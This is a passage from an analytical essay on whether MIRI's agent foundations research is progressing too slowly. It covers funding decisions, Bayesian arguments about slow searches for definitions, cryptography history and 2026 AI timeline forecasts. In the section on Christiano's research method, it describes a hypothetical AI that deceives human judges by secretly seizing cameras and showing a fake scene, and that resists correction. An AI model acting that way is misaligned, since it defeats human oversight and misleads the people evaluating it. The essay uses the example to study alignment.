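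He also counted it against the work that few AI researchers supported it, but he took seriously the possibility that they were overlooking something. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, mainly because a few philosophers who had studied it seriously told him so. Few others in the profession had taken it up, which suggested to him that experts can ignore good work for social reasons. He doubted that this explained AI researchers' reaction, because the reviewers had generally described MIRI's papers accurately and other topics that MIRI had promoted, such as corrigibility, had attracted researchers at Berkeley.

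Soares replied that MIRI didn't expect anyone to prove an advanced system safe before running it. He worried about early design choices that look minor but turn out to be very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security holes decades later. He thought basic theory could help designers choose the right tools and tell whether they were getting closer to a solution.

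Dewey's estimate is about relevance, so faster work would barely change it. The leading AI systems built since then use deep learning, the case in which he and the advisors expected least from agent foundations. Despite his doubts, he wanted MIRI to continue at roughly its existing size. Its researchers had thought carefully about AI risk for years and were much more hopeful than he was, so he thought it would be a mistake to put the chance as low as 1%. He also wanted people to be able to find out if the work mattered more than it seemed to.

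### What changed after logical induction

Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. That was not far below the amount it had declined to give in 2016, and it made the decision sooner than planned.

The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the wider field. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

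This supports part of Soares's reply. The reviewers in 2016 saw little value in two papers that led to a result an eminent researcher admired a year later. A field's intermediate steps towards a definition may look pointless to anyone who can't see where they lead.

But the evidence comes from one anonymous reviewer. When an outsider later asked about the decision, Open Philanthropy replied that it didn't have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. It was also still sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable when it renewed the grant, after weighing all its advisors' opinions and arguments. It had become more confident only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable.

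### MIRI's forecasts and grades

MIRI also predicted how much progress it would make on each topic in the coming year, then graded itself at the end of the year. Its review of 2016 lists the forecasts and grades for two years.

| Topic | 2015 forecast | 2015 grade | 2016 forecast | 2016 grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and world-models | Modest | Sizable | Sizable | Sizable |
| Decision theory | Modest | Modest | Modest | Modest |
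| Trust in successors | Modest | Modest | Limited | Modest to strong |
| Error tolerance | Modest | Limited | Modest | Limited |
| Value specification | Limited | Limited | Modest | Weak to modest |

Of the ten forecasts, five were right, two were too low and three were too high. Predicting "modest" for all ten would have got three right. So MIRI had some idea of where progress would come from, although ten forecasts are too few to show much skill, and MIRI graded its own work on a scale without exact definitions.

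Progress exceeded the forecasts in the more mathematical topics, which concern how an ideal agent should reason, largely because of logical induction and the work that led up to it. All three disappointments were in error tolerance and value specification, which concern how to keep such an agent under control. MIRI had meant to concentrate on those two topics in 2016.

MIRI explained that its work on the two lagging topics was still very preliminary, and that writing up results and proposals had taken time away from research. Soares called the time spent on writing one of the main mistakes of 2016, and MIRI planned to write fewer papers in 2017. This was a strange conclusion, because a few months earlier he had suggested that reviewers might have missed the point of two papers because they were poorly explained. The plan to write less also made the next few years of work harder for outsiders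 to judge, even before MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private.

### MIRI runs out of time

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. This was MIRI's first public admission of failure, and it referred to the newer programme, which relied heavily on engineering, rather than to agent foundations. Over the next two years, MIRI supported agent foundations on a small scale, and the team stayed the same size because MIRI didn't try to expand it.

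In a strategy update in early 2024, MIRI judged that the AI alignment field, itself included, had made little progress compared with what was needed, and that most researchers were working on side issues or assuming the main difficulties away. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been more impressive than some of its staff expected. MIRI now doubted that technical work would have time to succeed unless governments slowed AI development, so it made policy and public communication its priorities. It thought less time was left, but its account does not suggest that agent foundations had become less productive.

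One MIRI staff member disagreed with the new priorities. In a note to the update, they argued that research was still the institute's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in time. The leadership had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that MIRI would sponsor with separate funds. MIRI also praised the team's "stellar work" in the announcement. Abram Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He lost much of his research time in the first half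 of the year to the discussions that led to the decision, and afterwards to looking for grants and jobs.

One reader of the announcement saw a contradiction in it. The point of pausing AI development is to use the extra time, so an organisation campaigning for a pause should want to fund the research that would fill it. A member of MIRI's staff replied that it still supported some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep paying for it. He personally thought it was good that the work existed. So a shortage of time can't have been the leaders' only reason, because the pause they were asking for would have given the team more of it.

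By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) had given a harsher verdict, writing that research on how to build AI far smarter than humans without causing a catastrophe had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", both at MIRI and elsewhere. This covers the whole field, including agent foundations, so it doesn't show that MIRI considered agent foundations slower than the alternatives. MIRI was also asking for donations to support a campaign against further AI development, and slow research is part of the case for that campaign. But it was also criticizing much of its own work as too slow, which makes the judgement more credible.

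In 2025 a MIRI employee, speaking only for himself, reviewed the institute's projects and called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". He thought it had done a lot of good research, and that many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency in AI. He described a separate research push around 2020 and 2021 as the right bet, but said it produced essentially nothing. His praise is compatible with MIRI's 2024 statement, since a team can do good work and still be too slow to prevent a disaster.

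### A tenth of the work?

Researchers disagreed about the pace even when they ignored the deadline. In January 2025 Ben Landau-Taylor argued in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that slowing AI development wouldn't by itself lead to wiser decisions about it. Readers in a forum discussion replied that the purpose of a delay would be to make technical progress, then argued about whether even a hundred years would be enough.

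A writer who works at Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, saw real progress in areas such as decision theory and logical induction, but it didn't seem on track to amount to a clear tenth of what was needed. The writer wasn't sure that progress can be measured as a fraction like this, and guessed at a 25% chance of success with a century to build up the field carefully. The writer also thought that adding people hadn't helped much. The number working on alignment had grown about a hundredfold, by the writer's estimate, but most of them had avoided the central problems.

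If twelve years of agent foundations supplied exactly a tenth of the work and took the 55 to 160 researcher-years estimated earlier, the rest would take roughly another 500 to 1,400 researcher-years. The actual number could easily be far lower if someone has a new idea, or it could be far higher if an unforeseen obstacle appears.

Another participant thought the last ten years had gone well, especially for such a small field, and would "feel very good" about them "if we were a normal scientific field with no deadline." The difficulty, for this participant, was "the sheer lack of time." To illustrate the field's size, the participant compared it with the particle physics laboratory CERN, which costs about €1.2 billion a year, and guessed that this was more than everyone had spent on AI safety and governance in twenty years.

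The two writers judged different work. The pessimist was mostly thinking of agent foundations. The other writer's list included natural latents, QACI and learned optimisation, but also studies of the algorithms inside neural networks, explanations of how these networks generalise, and theories connecting AI to the brain. Someone who accepts all of that as progress towards a science of intelligence will see a faster pace than someone who counts only formal theories of agents.

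A third participant blamed the lack of people. He thought Garrabrant had done a large share of the decade's most valuable work, but that one person couldn't sustain the field alone. For progress comparable to that of successful sciences, he imagined a dozen people of that calibre at each of a dozen universities, or 144 in all. He concluded that humanity hadn't yet made even a half-serious attempt. The organisations listed under agent foundations in 2025 had eight people in total.

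A researcher in agent foundations agreed with much of this but thought the task might need hundreds of exceptional people, because understanding minds is harder than anything humanity has done before. The same researcher admired logical induction as a technical insight but didn't think it was especially valuable for making AI safe. Logical induction had won over Open Philanthropy's reviewer, and MIRI had called it possibly its most significant result. So even people in the field disagree about whether its best-known achievement counts as progress towards the goal.

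### A forecast for the end of 2025

Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher, was much more hopeful. In December 2023 he predicted that agent foundations would lead to a robust way of making AI safe by about 2030, and that he would have solid intermediate results by the end of 2025. He based this on a suspected symmetry in how agents think. An agent works backwards from effects to their causes when it interprets what it sees, and from the effects it wants to the actions that would cause them when it plans. If both are versions of the same operation, researchers could learn how agents think by studying the environment whose causes and effects agents have to trace backwards. He admitted that he didn't know whether this was a real insight or a misleading framework.

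A reader objected that 2030 might be too late. Ruthenis answered that he expected to solve the theoretical problems sooner. He hoped that by 2030 a "horde of mathematicians and engineers" would also have completed the job in a second stage.

The date for the intermediate results has passed, but the forecast is hard to score because he didn't specify what would count as solid. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents and Eisenstat's theory of condensation both appeared in time, and both concern how an agent might organise its model of the world. A generous judge could accept them as what he had in mind. But he had predicted results of his own, and none of the field's well-known theorems from those two years is his.

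## Is cryptography's slow start a reason for patience?

Agent foundations still has no agreed definition of a trustworthy agent, twelve years after its first research agenda. How much this should lower someone's hopes depends on how soon they expected a definition. Advocates of patience cite cryptography's slow start as a reason to have expected a long wait.

### What twelve years of waiting do to the odds

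Suppose you start with even odds. You think there's a 50% chance that a definition will come within thirty years, with every year equally likely, and a 50% chance that it will never come. If it's coming, there's a 60% chance that the first twelve years will pass without it, because 18 of the 30 years lie after them. If it's never coming, twelve empty years are certain. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that it's still on its way:

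(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5%

So the twelve years should lower your hopes from 50% to 37.5%, which is a modest drop.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, solve this kind of problem in general. In their main example, you're looking for a letter that your assistant puts in one of eight desk drawers 80% of the time. After four empty drawers, the chance that it's in the desk at all has dropped to 67%, and after seven it's 33%. But the chance that it's in the next drawer goes up, from 10% at the start to 17% and then 33%. If L is your initial hope and i of the n equally likely places have turned out empty, the two chances are:

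Success eventually = L(n − i) / (n − iL)

Success at the next place = L / (n − iL)

With L = 0.5 and n = 30, the formulas give these figures for the wait for a definition:

| Years without a definition | Chance that one will ever come | Chance that it comes in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.7% |
| 12 | 37.5% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 25 | 14% | 2.9% |
| 29 | 3.2% | 3.2% |

A supporter can therefore correctly say that a breakthrough next year is more likely than it was at the start, even though a critic is also right that the whole project is now less likely to succeed.

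Cryptography's history affects only one number in this calculation, the thirty years. If you had expected a definition within fifteen years or not at all, your estimate should now be down to 17%. If you had allowed sixty years, it should still be 44%. If you had been sure that nothing could arrive before the twentieth year, the first twelve shouldn't have changed your estimate. The history is a reason to allow a long time, but it isn't a reason to start at 50%, and the starting point matters more. With thirty years allowed, someone who started at 10% should now be at about 6%, and someone who started at 90% should be at 84%.

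Someone who starts out certain that a search will succeed won't lose confidence as it keeps failing. Falk and colleagues mention a story in which Sherlock Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl, so each empty bust makes him more hopeful about the next. Few researchers are that certain, but Alex Altair writes in *Agent Foundations* that he is "pretty sure" there are natural concepts of a corrigible agent and of a powerful optimiser that doesn't rapidly improve itself. The surer someone is of this, the less they will learn from waiting, so other people can learn little from that person's continued confidence after twelve years.

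### Milestones

The calculation so far assumes that you see nothing until the definition arrives. Most successful programmes show signs of progress earlier, so the lack of any sign can be much stronger evidence of failure than the lack of a definition. Suppose that by their twelfth year, 80% of the programmes that will eventually succeed have produced some clear sign, such as engineers outside the field using one of their concepts, and that only 20% of those that will fail have. With no such sign, your estimate of the chance of success should fall from 50% to 13%. With one, it should rise to 71%, even though there's still no definition.

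The choice of milestone matters a lot. Agent foundations has produced theorems, including those on logical induction and natural latents, but capable mathematicians will prove theorems even in a doomed programme. If 90% of successful programmes and 70% of doomed ones produce theorems, then having them raises the estimated chance of success only from 37.5% to about 44%. These figures are invented, but people who disagree about the field could substitute their own to see whether they disagree about the theorems or about something else.

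Cryptography would also have failed this test in 1961, when the public field had no milestones to show twelve years after Shannon's paper, yet giving up on it would have been a mistake. Hardly anyone was working on it publicly, so the lack of results was weak evidence of how hard the problem was. Once people were working on it, milestones came quickly, with RSA appearing within two years of Diffie and Hellman's paper. Agent foundations has had full-time researchers throughout its twelve years, so its lack of milestones is stronger evidence of difficulty than cryptography's was in 1961.

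### The searches nobody remembers

Cryptography's history shows that a slow search for a definition can succeed, but not how often slow searches do. People cite it as a reason for patience only because someone eventually found a workable definition of secure encryption. Suppose ten fields each search for a definition for twelve years without success, and only three ever find one, each after thirty years. Those three will have encouraging histories, but a field in its twelfth year has only a 30% chance of finding a definition.

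One reader of Altair's essay, who doesn't work in AI safety, made a similar point about mathematics in general. This reader argued that most pure mathematics will never have a practical use, and that we hear about the exceptions because they make good stories. Another reader replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and nobody concludes that experiments are hopeless. The second reader listed ideas that began with pure thought, including Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity, Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity and Turing's machines. A few successes like these could make up for many failures.

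The critic answered that forgotten experiments are a sign of the system working, because an experiment that contradicts a theory lets people discard the theory. If researchers can't think of a relevant experiment, they can't find out that their theory is wrong for the job.

The defender has a good argument for funding agent foundations, since a small chance of something very valuable can be worth paying for. It's a weaker argument for patience, which requires some reason to expect researchers to find the definition.

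### How long other definitions took

A better test would include other attempts to turn an everyday idea into an exact definition, among them some that failed.

The quickest success was the definition of computation. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that could determine whether any given statement of logic is valid. To prove that no such procedure exists, someone first had to define what a procedure is. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each did so in 1936, in very different terms, and Turing showed that the two definitions cover the same calculations.

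Defining randomness took much longer. In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed that an endless series of coin tosses is random if the share of heads settles down and no rule for choosing which tosses to bet on gives a different share. But he didn't specify which rules count. If every rule does, no series is random, because for any series some rule picks exactly the heads. Church suggested in 1940 that only rules a computer could follow should count. Jean Ville had already shown in 1939 that this wouldn't be enough. For any such list of rules, he could construct a series that passes them all but never has more tails than heads, whereas with a real coin the lead keeps changing. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf required a random series to pass every statistical test that a program could specify, which excludes Ville's series.

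In the case of privacy, the definition people wanted turned out to be impossible. Tore Dalenius suggested in 1977 that published statistics shouldn't let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned without them. Cynthia Dwork proved in 2006 that useful statistics can't meet this standard. If a survey shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer who knows that a man smokes learns something about his health, even if he never took part. Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a weaker standard that year, now called differential privacy. It compares what would happen with and without one person's data:

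Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

Here D and D′ are databases that differ in one person's record, K is the method that turns a database into published statistics by adding random noise, and S is any set of possible results. If ε is small, one person's taking part hardly changes the probability of any result.

Other searches for definitions are still going on. Psychologists published a symposium on the nature of intelligence in 1921, and in 2007 Legg and Hutter collected about seventy definitions of it. Erwin Schrödinger published *What Is Life?* in 1944, and biologists still disagree about whether viruses are alive. In 1948 the mathematician Warren Weaver called for a science of "organized complexity", and researchers have since suggested dozens of ways to measure it.

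| Idea | Start | Accepted definition | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Hilbert and Ackermann, 1928 | Church and Turing, 1936 | 8 |
| Privacy of statistics | Dalenius, 1977 | Dwork and colleagues, 2006 | 29 |
| Secure encryption | Shannon, 1949 | Goldwasser and Micali, 1982 | 33 |
| Randomness of a sequence | Von Mises, 1919 | Martin-Löf, 1966 | 47 |
| Complexity of organised systems | Warren Weaver, 1948 | None | 78 so far |
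| Life | Schrödinger, 1944 | None | 82 so far |
| Intelligence | Psychologists' symposium, 1921 | None | 105 so far |

This isn't a random sample, so four successes out of seven doesn't tell us how often attempts at definition succeed. The successes all come from theoretical computer science or nearby fields, and each has a textbook definition and a clear starting point in print. The failures are well-known disputes. The starting dates are also debatable, most obviously for life, which people have been trying to define since antiquity.

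The table is more useful for judging how long successes take. Cryptography wasn't unusually slow, and only one of the four definitions arrived within twelve years. If we use this proportion in the Bayesian example, a search that will eventually succeed has a 75% chance of finding nothing in its first twelve years, instead of 60%. After twelve such years, the estimated chance of success falls from 50% to 43%, instead of to 37.5%. This supports patience, but only slightly, because there are only four cases.

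At least two of the long waits were partly due to a missing tool. Church's and Martin-Löf's definitions of randomness rely on the concept of a program, which dates from 1936, and semantic security relies on complexity theory. In 1930 von Mises couldn't have known that his problem needed a theory of computation. Agent foundations may also lack a tool it needs. If so, that tool might well come from people who have never heard of the field, and more work of the present kind wouldn't necessarily bring it closer.

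The failures also lacked counterexamples that everyone accepted. Ville's sequence settled an argument because everyone could see that it wasn't random, but biologists can disagree about whether it matters that a definition of life includes fire or excludes mules.

### Shannon began with a definition

Shannon's 1949 paper already contained an exact definition of perfect secrecy and a proof of how long a key it requires. This gave later cryptographers the precise task of finding out what they could achieve with shorter keys against a weaker attacker. If agent foundations has no equivalent of perfect secrecy, it hasn't yet reached the point from which cryptography took thirty-three years to get to semantic security.

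A defender could reply that Solomonoff's ideal reasoner is the equivalent. Shannon's enemy has unlimited time, and Solomonoff's reasoner has unlimited computing power and sits outside its environment. Embedded agency would then be the attempt to drop these assumptions, just as semantic security dropped the assumption of an enemy with unlimited time. The parallel is good, but it moves the start of the search to 1964, sixty-two years ago. Defenders would have to add that hardly anyone worked on the problem for most of that time, which is also true of cryptography.

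Another difference is that perfect secrecy describes what the house seller wants. She would happily use the one-time pad if the keys weren't so long. Solomonoff's reasoner, however, only makes predictions, and nobody would know how to turn it into an agent they could trust, even with unlimited computing power.

### Schemes that people could break

Goldwasser and Micali learned from schemes that others had written down and broken. Agent foundations has no trustworthy agent to break, so it may lack the feedback that made the definition of secure encryption possible.

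Finding failures on paper can replace some of this feedback. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy on its 2016 review of MIRI, describes one way to do this in *My research methodology* (2021). He thinks of a way to train an AI, then tries to tell a plausible story in which the AI deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he rejects the method without having to build the system. For example, suppose an AI looks for plans whose predicted results, shown as video, look good to human judges. In Christiano's story, the AI understands the world better than the judges do, and it finds a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and shows them a fake scene that looks better than anything it could really achieve.

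The stories can also turn out to be wrong. In one, an AI models the world atom by atom, so its predictions don't involve any concepts that people could check. Christiano realised that this story was impossible as told, because the AI would have to simulate the computer it was running on. But if the AI's model is less detailed and still unfamiliar to people, the contradiction disappears and people still can't check the concepts it uses.

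Christiano compares his method to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually turned them into definitions such as semantic security. He concedes that most parts of theoretical computer science move past this stage quickly. He thinks this is partly a matter of taste, since theorists have become unwilling to work on things that are hard to formalise, and partly because academics tend to choose problems they can solve. Since very few people were working on AI alignment in his way, he thought it unclear whether the work had taken unusually long.

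His comparison is weaker when people disagree about whether a scheme has failed. Anyone could repeat the calculation showing that mental poker leaked information about the cards. But a story about the world always leaves out details, so people can disagree about whether it's plausible, and Christiano calls his own problem statement "incredibly imprecise". Agent foundations has less of this problem when its proposals are mathematical. Löb's theorem rules out a simple kind of trust between an agent and its successor as firmly as Ville's sequence ruled out a definition of randomness.

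Christiano also expects research of this kind to end either with a solution or with a clear picture of why the problem can't be solved. He says this happens surprisingly often in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In 2021 he gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible story of failure. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter. The Bayesian example leaves out useful failures, such as Dwork's proof that Dalenius's kind of privacy was impossible. That proof ended the search for it, and a replacement definition appeared in the same year.

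### An attacker is easier to describe than a good goal

A cryptographer can say exactly what an eavesdropper has and wants. It may be impossible to define a good powerful AI in the same way, because nobody can write down everything people want from one.

Goldwasser and Micali defined security by comparing an attacker's success with and without the ciphertext, counting any advantage as a failure. This meant they didn't have to list the facts about a message that would be harmful to reveal. Differential privacy similarly compares the results of an analysis with and without one person's data. If someone could define a trustworthy agent by such a comparison, they wouldn't need a complete account of human values.

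Armstrong's utility indifference was one such attempt. It compares the agent's expected score when its off switch is pressed with its expected score when it isn't. This removed a danger but didn't produce the behaviour people wanted. A better comparison may exist, but the failure shows why defining what people want from an agent is harder than defining secrecy. A cipher's designer only wants to keep an eavesdropper from learning anything, while people want an agent to do some things as well as avoid others.

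Most of Soares and Fallenstein's agenda sets aside the choice of goal, so most of the problem doesn't involve human values, but it still involves the physical world. In the game that defines secure encryption, the key, the messages and the ciphertext are all strings of symbols. A definition of an agent that accepts correction has to refer to switches, people and interference with either, and keep referring to the same things when the agent's model of the world changes.

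Some people doubt that AI safety needs a central definition. One alignment researcher considers cryptography a special case and expects AI safety to resemble nuclear or air safety, where engineers add precautions and repair weaknesses until the risk is low enough. The same researcher allows that some precautions depend on theory. Engineers couldn't have made aircraft safe without understanding how air flows, for example, and a similar theory could be missing for AI.

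### Is agent foundations more like the theory of computation?

In *Agent Foundations*, Altair argues that the field instead resembles the theory of computation, which made rapid progress without experiments. A program can run on silicon, gears or paper, so once mathematicians had a good definition of computation, they could work out its consequences by thinking. Being asked what experiments he plans feels to Altair like being asked "why I haven't soldered up a prototype," because he believes that agents also don't depend on what they are made of.

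Altair has two reasons for thinking experiments wouldn't help. One is that the powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist, and building one to study it would be too dangerous. He doesn't think present AI models show the phenomenon he is interested in. The other is that researchers already have the information they need. In chemistry, many laws would be consistent with everyday experience, so chemists had to do experiments to find the right ones. In AI, he says, we already know the basic laws, because they are the mathematics of computation and of learning algorithms, but we don't know which behaviour will follow from them.

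He admits that some experience is necessary. He thinks Archimedes couldn't have developed the theory of computation, because nothing in his life would have pointed him towards the idea of a computing machine, but that people in Charles Babbage's nineteenth century could have done it without first inventing the transistor, if they had thought the world depended on it. Altair adds that much of the theory of quantum computers came before the machines did.

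The critic's longest objection is that researchers already have subjects for experiments. Humans are intelligent and pursue goals at least some of the time, and anyone can cheaply test present AI models. If a theory of agents doesn't apply to either, it's hard to see why it should apply to the first very powerful AI. The critic also argues that some information is missing. People behave like ideal agents in some ways and not in others, and nobody knows how far the same will be true of future AI. This may be the most important question for someone deciding whether to rely on a theory of ideal agents, and thinking alone won't answer it.

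This objection has become stronger since Altair wrote, because AI systems now carry out long tasks with little supervision. A researcher who believes that any capable agent will develop certain habits can look for them in these systems. If the habits don't appear, the systems may just not be capable enough yet, but at some level of ability that explanation will stop being convincing.

The critic also suggests that computation may be an unusually neat subject. Researchers have tried to formalise many ideas that seemed clear, and this one happened to work very well. Comparing agents with computation assumes that agents can be formalised successfully too. Computation was by far the fastest of the four definitions in the table, so we probably shouldn't expect agent foundations to be as quick, and it has already taken longer. But for decades randomness and privacy also looked too vague to define,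 so computation isn't a unique case.

In 1936 a computer was a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing's paper answered Hilbert and Ackermann's question about logic. Altair is therefore mistaken when he writes that Turing had considerable experience with computers and wanted to understand computation in order to build better ones. The correction helps Altair in one way, because Turing reached his definition by thinking about what a person does with a pencil and paper, which is close to what Altair hopes to do with agents. But Turing also had the advantage of a precise question, and it was clear when he had settled it. The closest thing agent foundations has may be the question of whether an agent can trust its successor.

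Altair's other examples are less helpful to him. He points out that nuclear physicists got the first reactions and explosions mostly right at the first attempt, but they had spent years measuring how neutrons behave in uranium before they built the first reactor in 1942. Cosmologists, whom he also mentions, can observe the universe even though they can't experiment on it.

The history of encryption suggests a compromise between Altair and his critic. Lipton found the marked cards, and Goldwasser and Micali found their definition, without laboratory experiments, but they had counterexamples that could prove them wrong. A theory of agents might manage without experiments for a long time if it had an equally good supply of counterexamples. It would still need experiments or practical use to show that it applies to real systems, as Bleichenbacher's attack on web servers showed for encryption.

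### The case for pessimism

Cryptography's history made at least one person who knows the field less hopeful about AI. That person, probably Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, made the argument in a forum comment. The commenter claims to be familiar with cryptography, which fits Dai. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists a text he wrote on a mathematical technique in cryptography, and his posts from 1994 to 1996 on Cypherpunks, a mailing list for people interested in using cryptography to protect privacy.

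The comment begins with a concession to optimists that it can be a mistake to give up on a strange idea too early, since public-key cryptography seemed impossible to most people and turned out to work.

1. In most of computer science, it's relatively easy to define a concept, prove theorems about it, and run a program to see whether it works.
2. All of this will be many times harder for AI alignment. Even if an idea is right, researchers may be unable to become confident of it, or to tell it apart from similar ideas that are wrong.
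3. Cryptographers had the easier task, and they still took decades to refine the idea of security into a definition that covers attackers who can get ciphertexts decrypted.
4. The earliest public-key schemes that people actually used were all broken, although later schemes built on them.
5. If alignment develops in the same way but more slowly, researchers may have only plausible ideas by the time they need reliable ones.
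6. Plausible ideas could be worse than none, because they might make people feel safe enough to build more powerful AI or to neglect other ways of reducing the risk.

The history in the third and fourth steps is roughly right but needs qualifying. Researchers reached the stronger definition about fifteen years after Diffie and Hellman's paper, so "decades" is true only if we count from Shannon. People did break the early schemes, but they didn't always break the underlying mathematics. In a 1999 survey of attacks on RSA, Boneh judged that factoring methods were still far from threatening it. Bleichenbacher had just broken the way web servers used RSA, but engineers could fix that by changing how messages were prepared before encryption. Merkle and Hellman's knapsack scheme was a worse failure because its central idea was unsafe.

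This partly supports the pessimist, since RSA was nearly right and still failed in use. But people could repair it. Cryptographers learned something from each attack, and when a cipher was broken, its users usually lost some secrets or money. The argument is much more worrying if the first serious failure of a very capable AI would leave nobody able to repair it.

The sixth step applies to any safety method, not only agent foundations, because any method can make people overconfident. One without an exact definition may do so more easily, since nobody can say what it fails to cover. Users of a security definition can at least see which attacks it leaves out.

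In the discussion of Christiano's essay, a reader who had also become more pessimistic because of cryptography asked why Christiano hadn't. He replied that he wasn't sure, and that he might change his mind if he went through cases where careful analyses had failed in subtle and surprising ways. But in his experience, theorists can usually think of an attack on a real system before anyone carries it out, and the system's builders just don't consider it important enough to prevent. He guessed that for almost any practical system with a supposed proof of security, he could quickly describe an attack that the proof doesn't rule out.

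He also doubted that the two problems are alike. Cryptographers have to assume that attackers exist and build something that resists them, whereas much of the task with AI is to avoid creating an adversary. He wasn't sure that this would go the same way.

The history of encryption offers some support for both views. Rackoff and Simon's definition covered attacks like Bleichenbacher's seven years before he published his, which fits Christiano's view that the knowledge often exists and nobody acts on it. Mental poker fits the pessimist's view better, because three of the world's best cryptographers missed a leak that can be found with one short calculation.

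## Could the work be finished before advanced AI arrives?

People who call agent foundations too slow often conflate doubt that the programme will ever work with doubt that it will finish before advanced AI arrives. Different evidence should settle each doubt. A strong new theorem is a reason to think the programme will eventually work, but it doesn't change the date by which anyone needs the results.

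### Eight per cent in four years

In the Bayesian example, twelve years without a definition lowered the chance of ever getting one from 50% to 37.5%, and left eighteen equally likely years in which it could still come. If advanced AI arrives t years from now, and t is no more than eighteen, the chance that the definition comes first is:

P(in time) = 0.375 × t / 18

With four years left, this is about 8%. With ten it's 21%, and with eighteen it's the full 37.5%.

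With a deadline four years away, the programme would probably miss it even if it were certain to succeed within its thirty years. Its chance of finishing in time would be only 4/18, or 22%. A clear sign of progress, which raised the chance of eventual success to 71% in the same example, would raise the chance of success within four years to 16%.

Spreading the probability evenly over eighteen years overstates the chance of an early result if a definition needs long groundwork, because the later years are then more likely than the early ones. Someone who expects nothing before the twentieth year should put the chance of meeting a four-year deadline at zero.

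People also need time to put a definition into practice. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (AI Frontiers, 2026) cites an estimate by NIST, the US standards agency, that engineers have historically taken 10 to 20 years to bring new encryption algorithms into use. AI developers might be quicker, because only a few companies train the leading models and they replace them often. But if they needed two years to turn a definition of a trustworthy agent into a way of training one, a four-year deadline would leave researchers only two years to find the definition, and their chance of finding it in time would drop from 8% to 4%.

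### When the deadline might fall

The shortest forecasts date from November 2026, and a single report prompted most of them. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI's help with the research explained roughly 80% of the extra speed. Outsiders can't check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative.

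Five days later the AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress. They mean, roughly, an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

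They extended recent trends in several ways. Extrapolating either the latest rate of progress or the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives the second half of 2027. Extrapolating how much faster employees say AI makes them gives mid-2028. Among runs of the full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. These results agree fairly well, but they rely heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

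The group's forecasts have also moved a long way in a short time, so they could move back. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought one member's median for an automated programmer forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, AI Futures Project still thought the world was moving at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI's acceleration of research was about five months ahead of that scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such an acceleration below 4%.

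Others who take the danger seriously are more cautious about the date. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but if nobody slows down, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was a reasonable chance of a disaster killing very large numbers of people within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls such fears outliers and reports that most people in AI safety think these extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

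The technologist Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the evidence behind the short forecasts. Forecasters often measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need, but they mostly use tasks that a computer can grade. Naam looked at data OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's real work, and found that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave tasks 33 and 41 times as long. About five doublings would close a 33-fold gap, which would happen quickly if the length at OpenAI doubled every few months, but Naam finds that it grew much more slowly between June and October.

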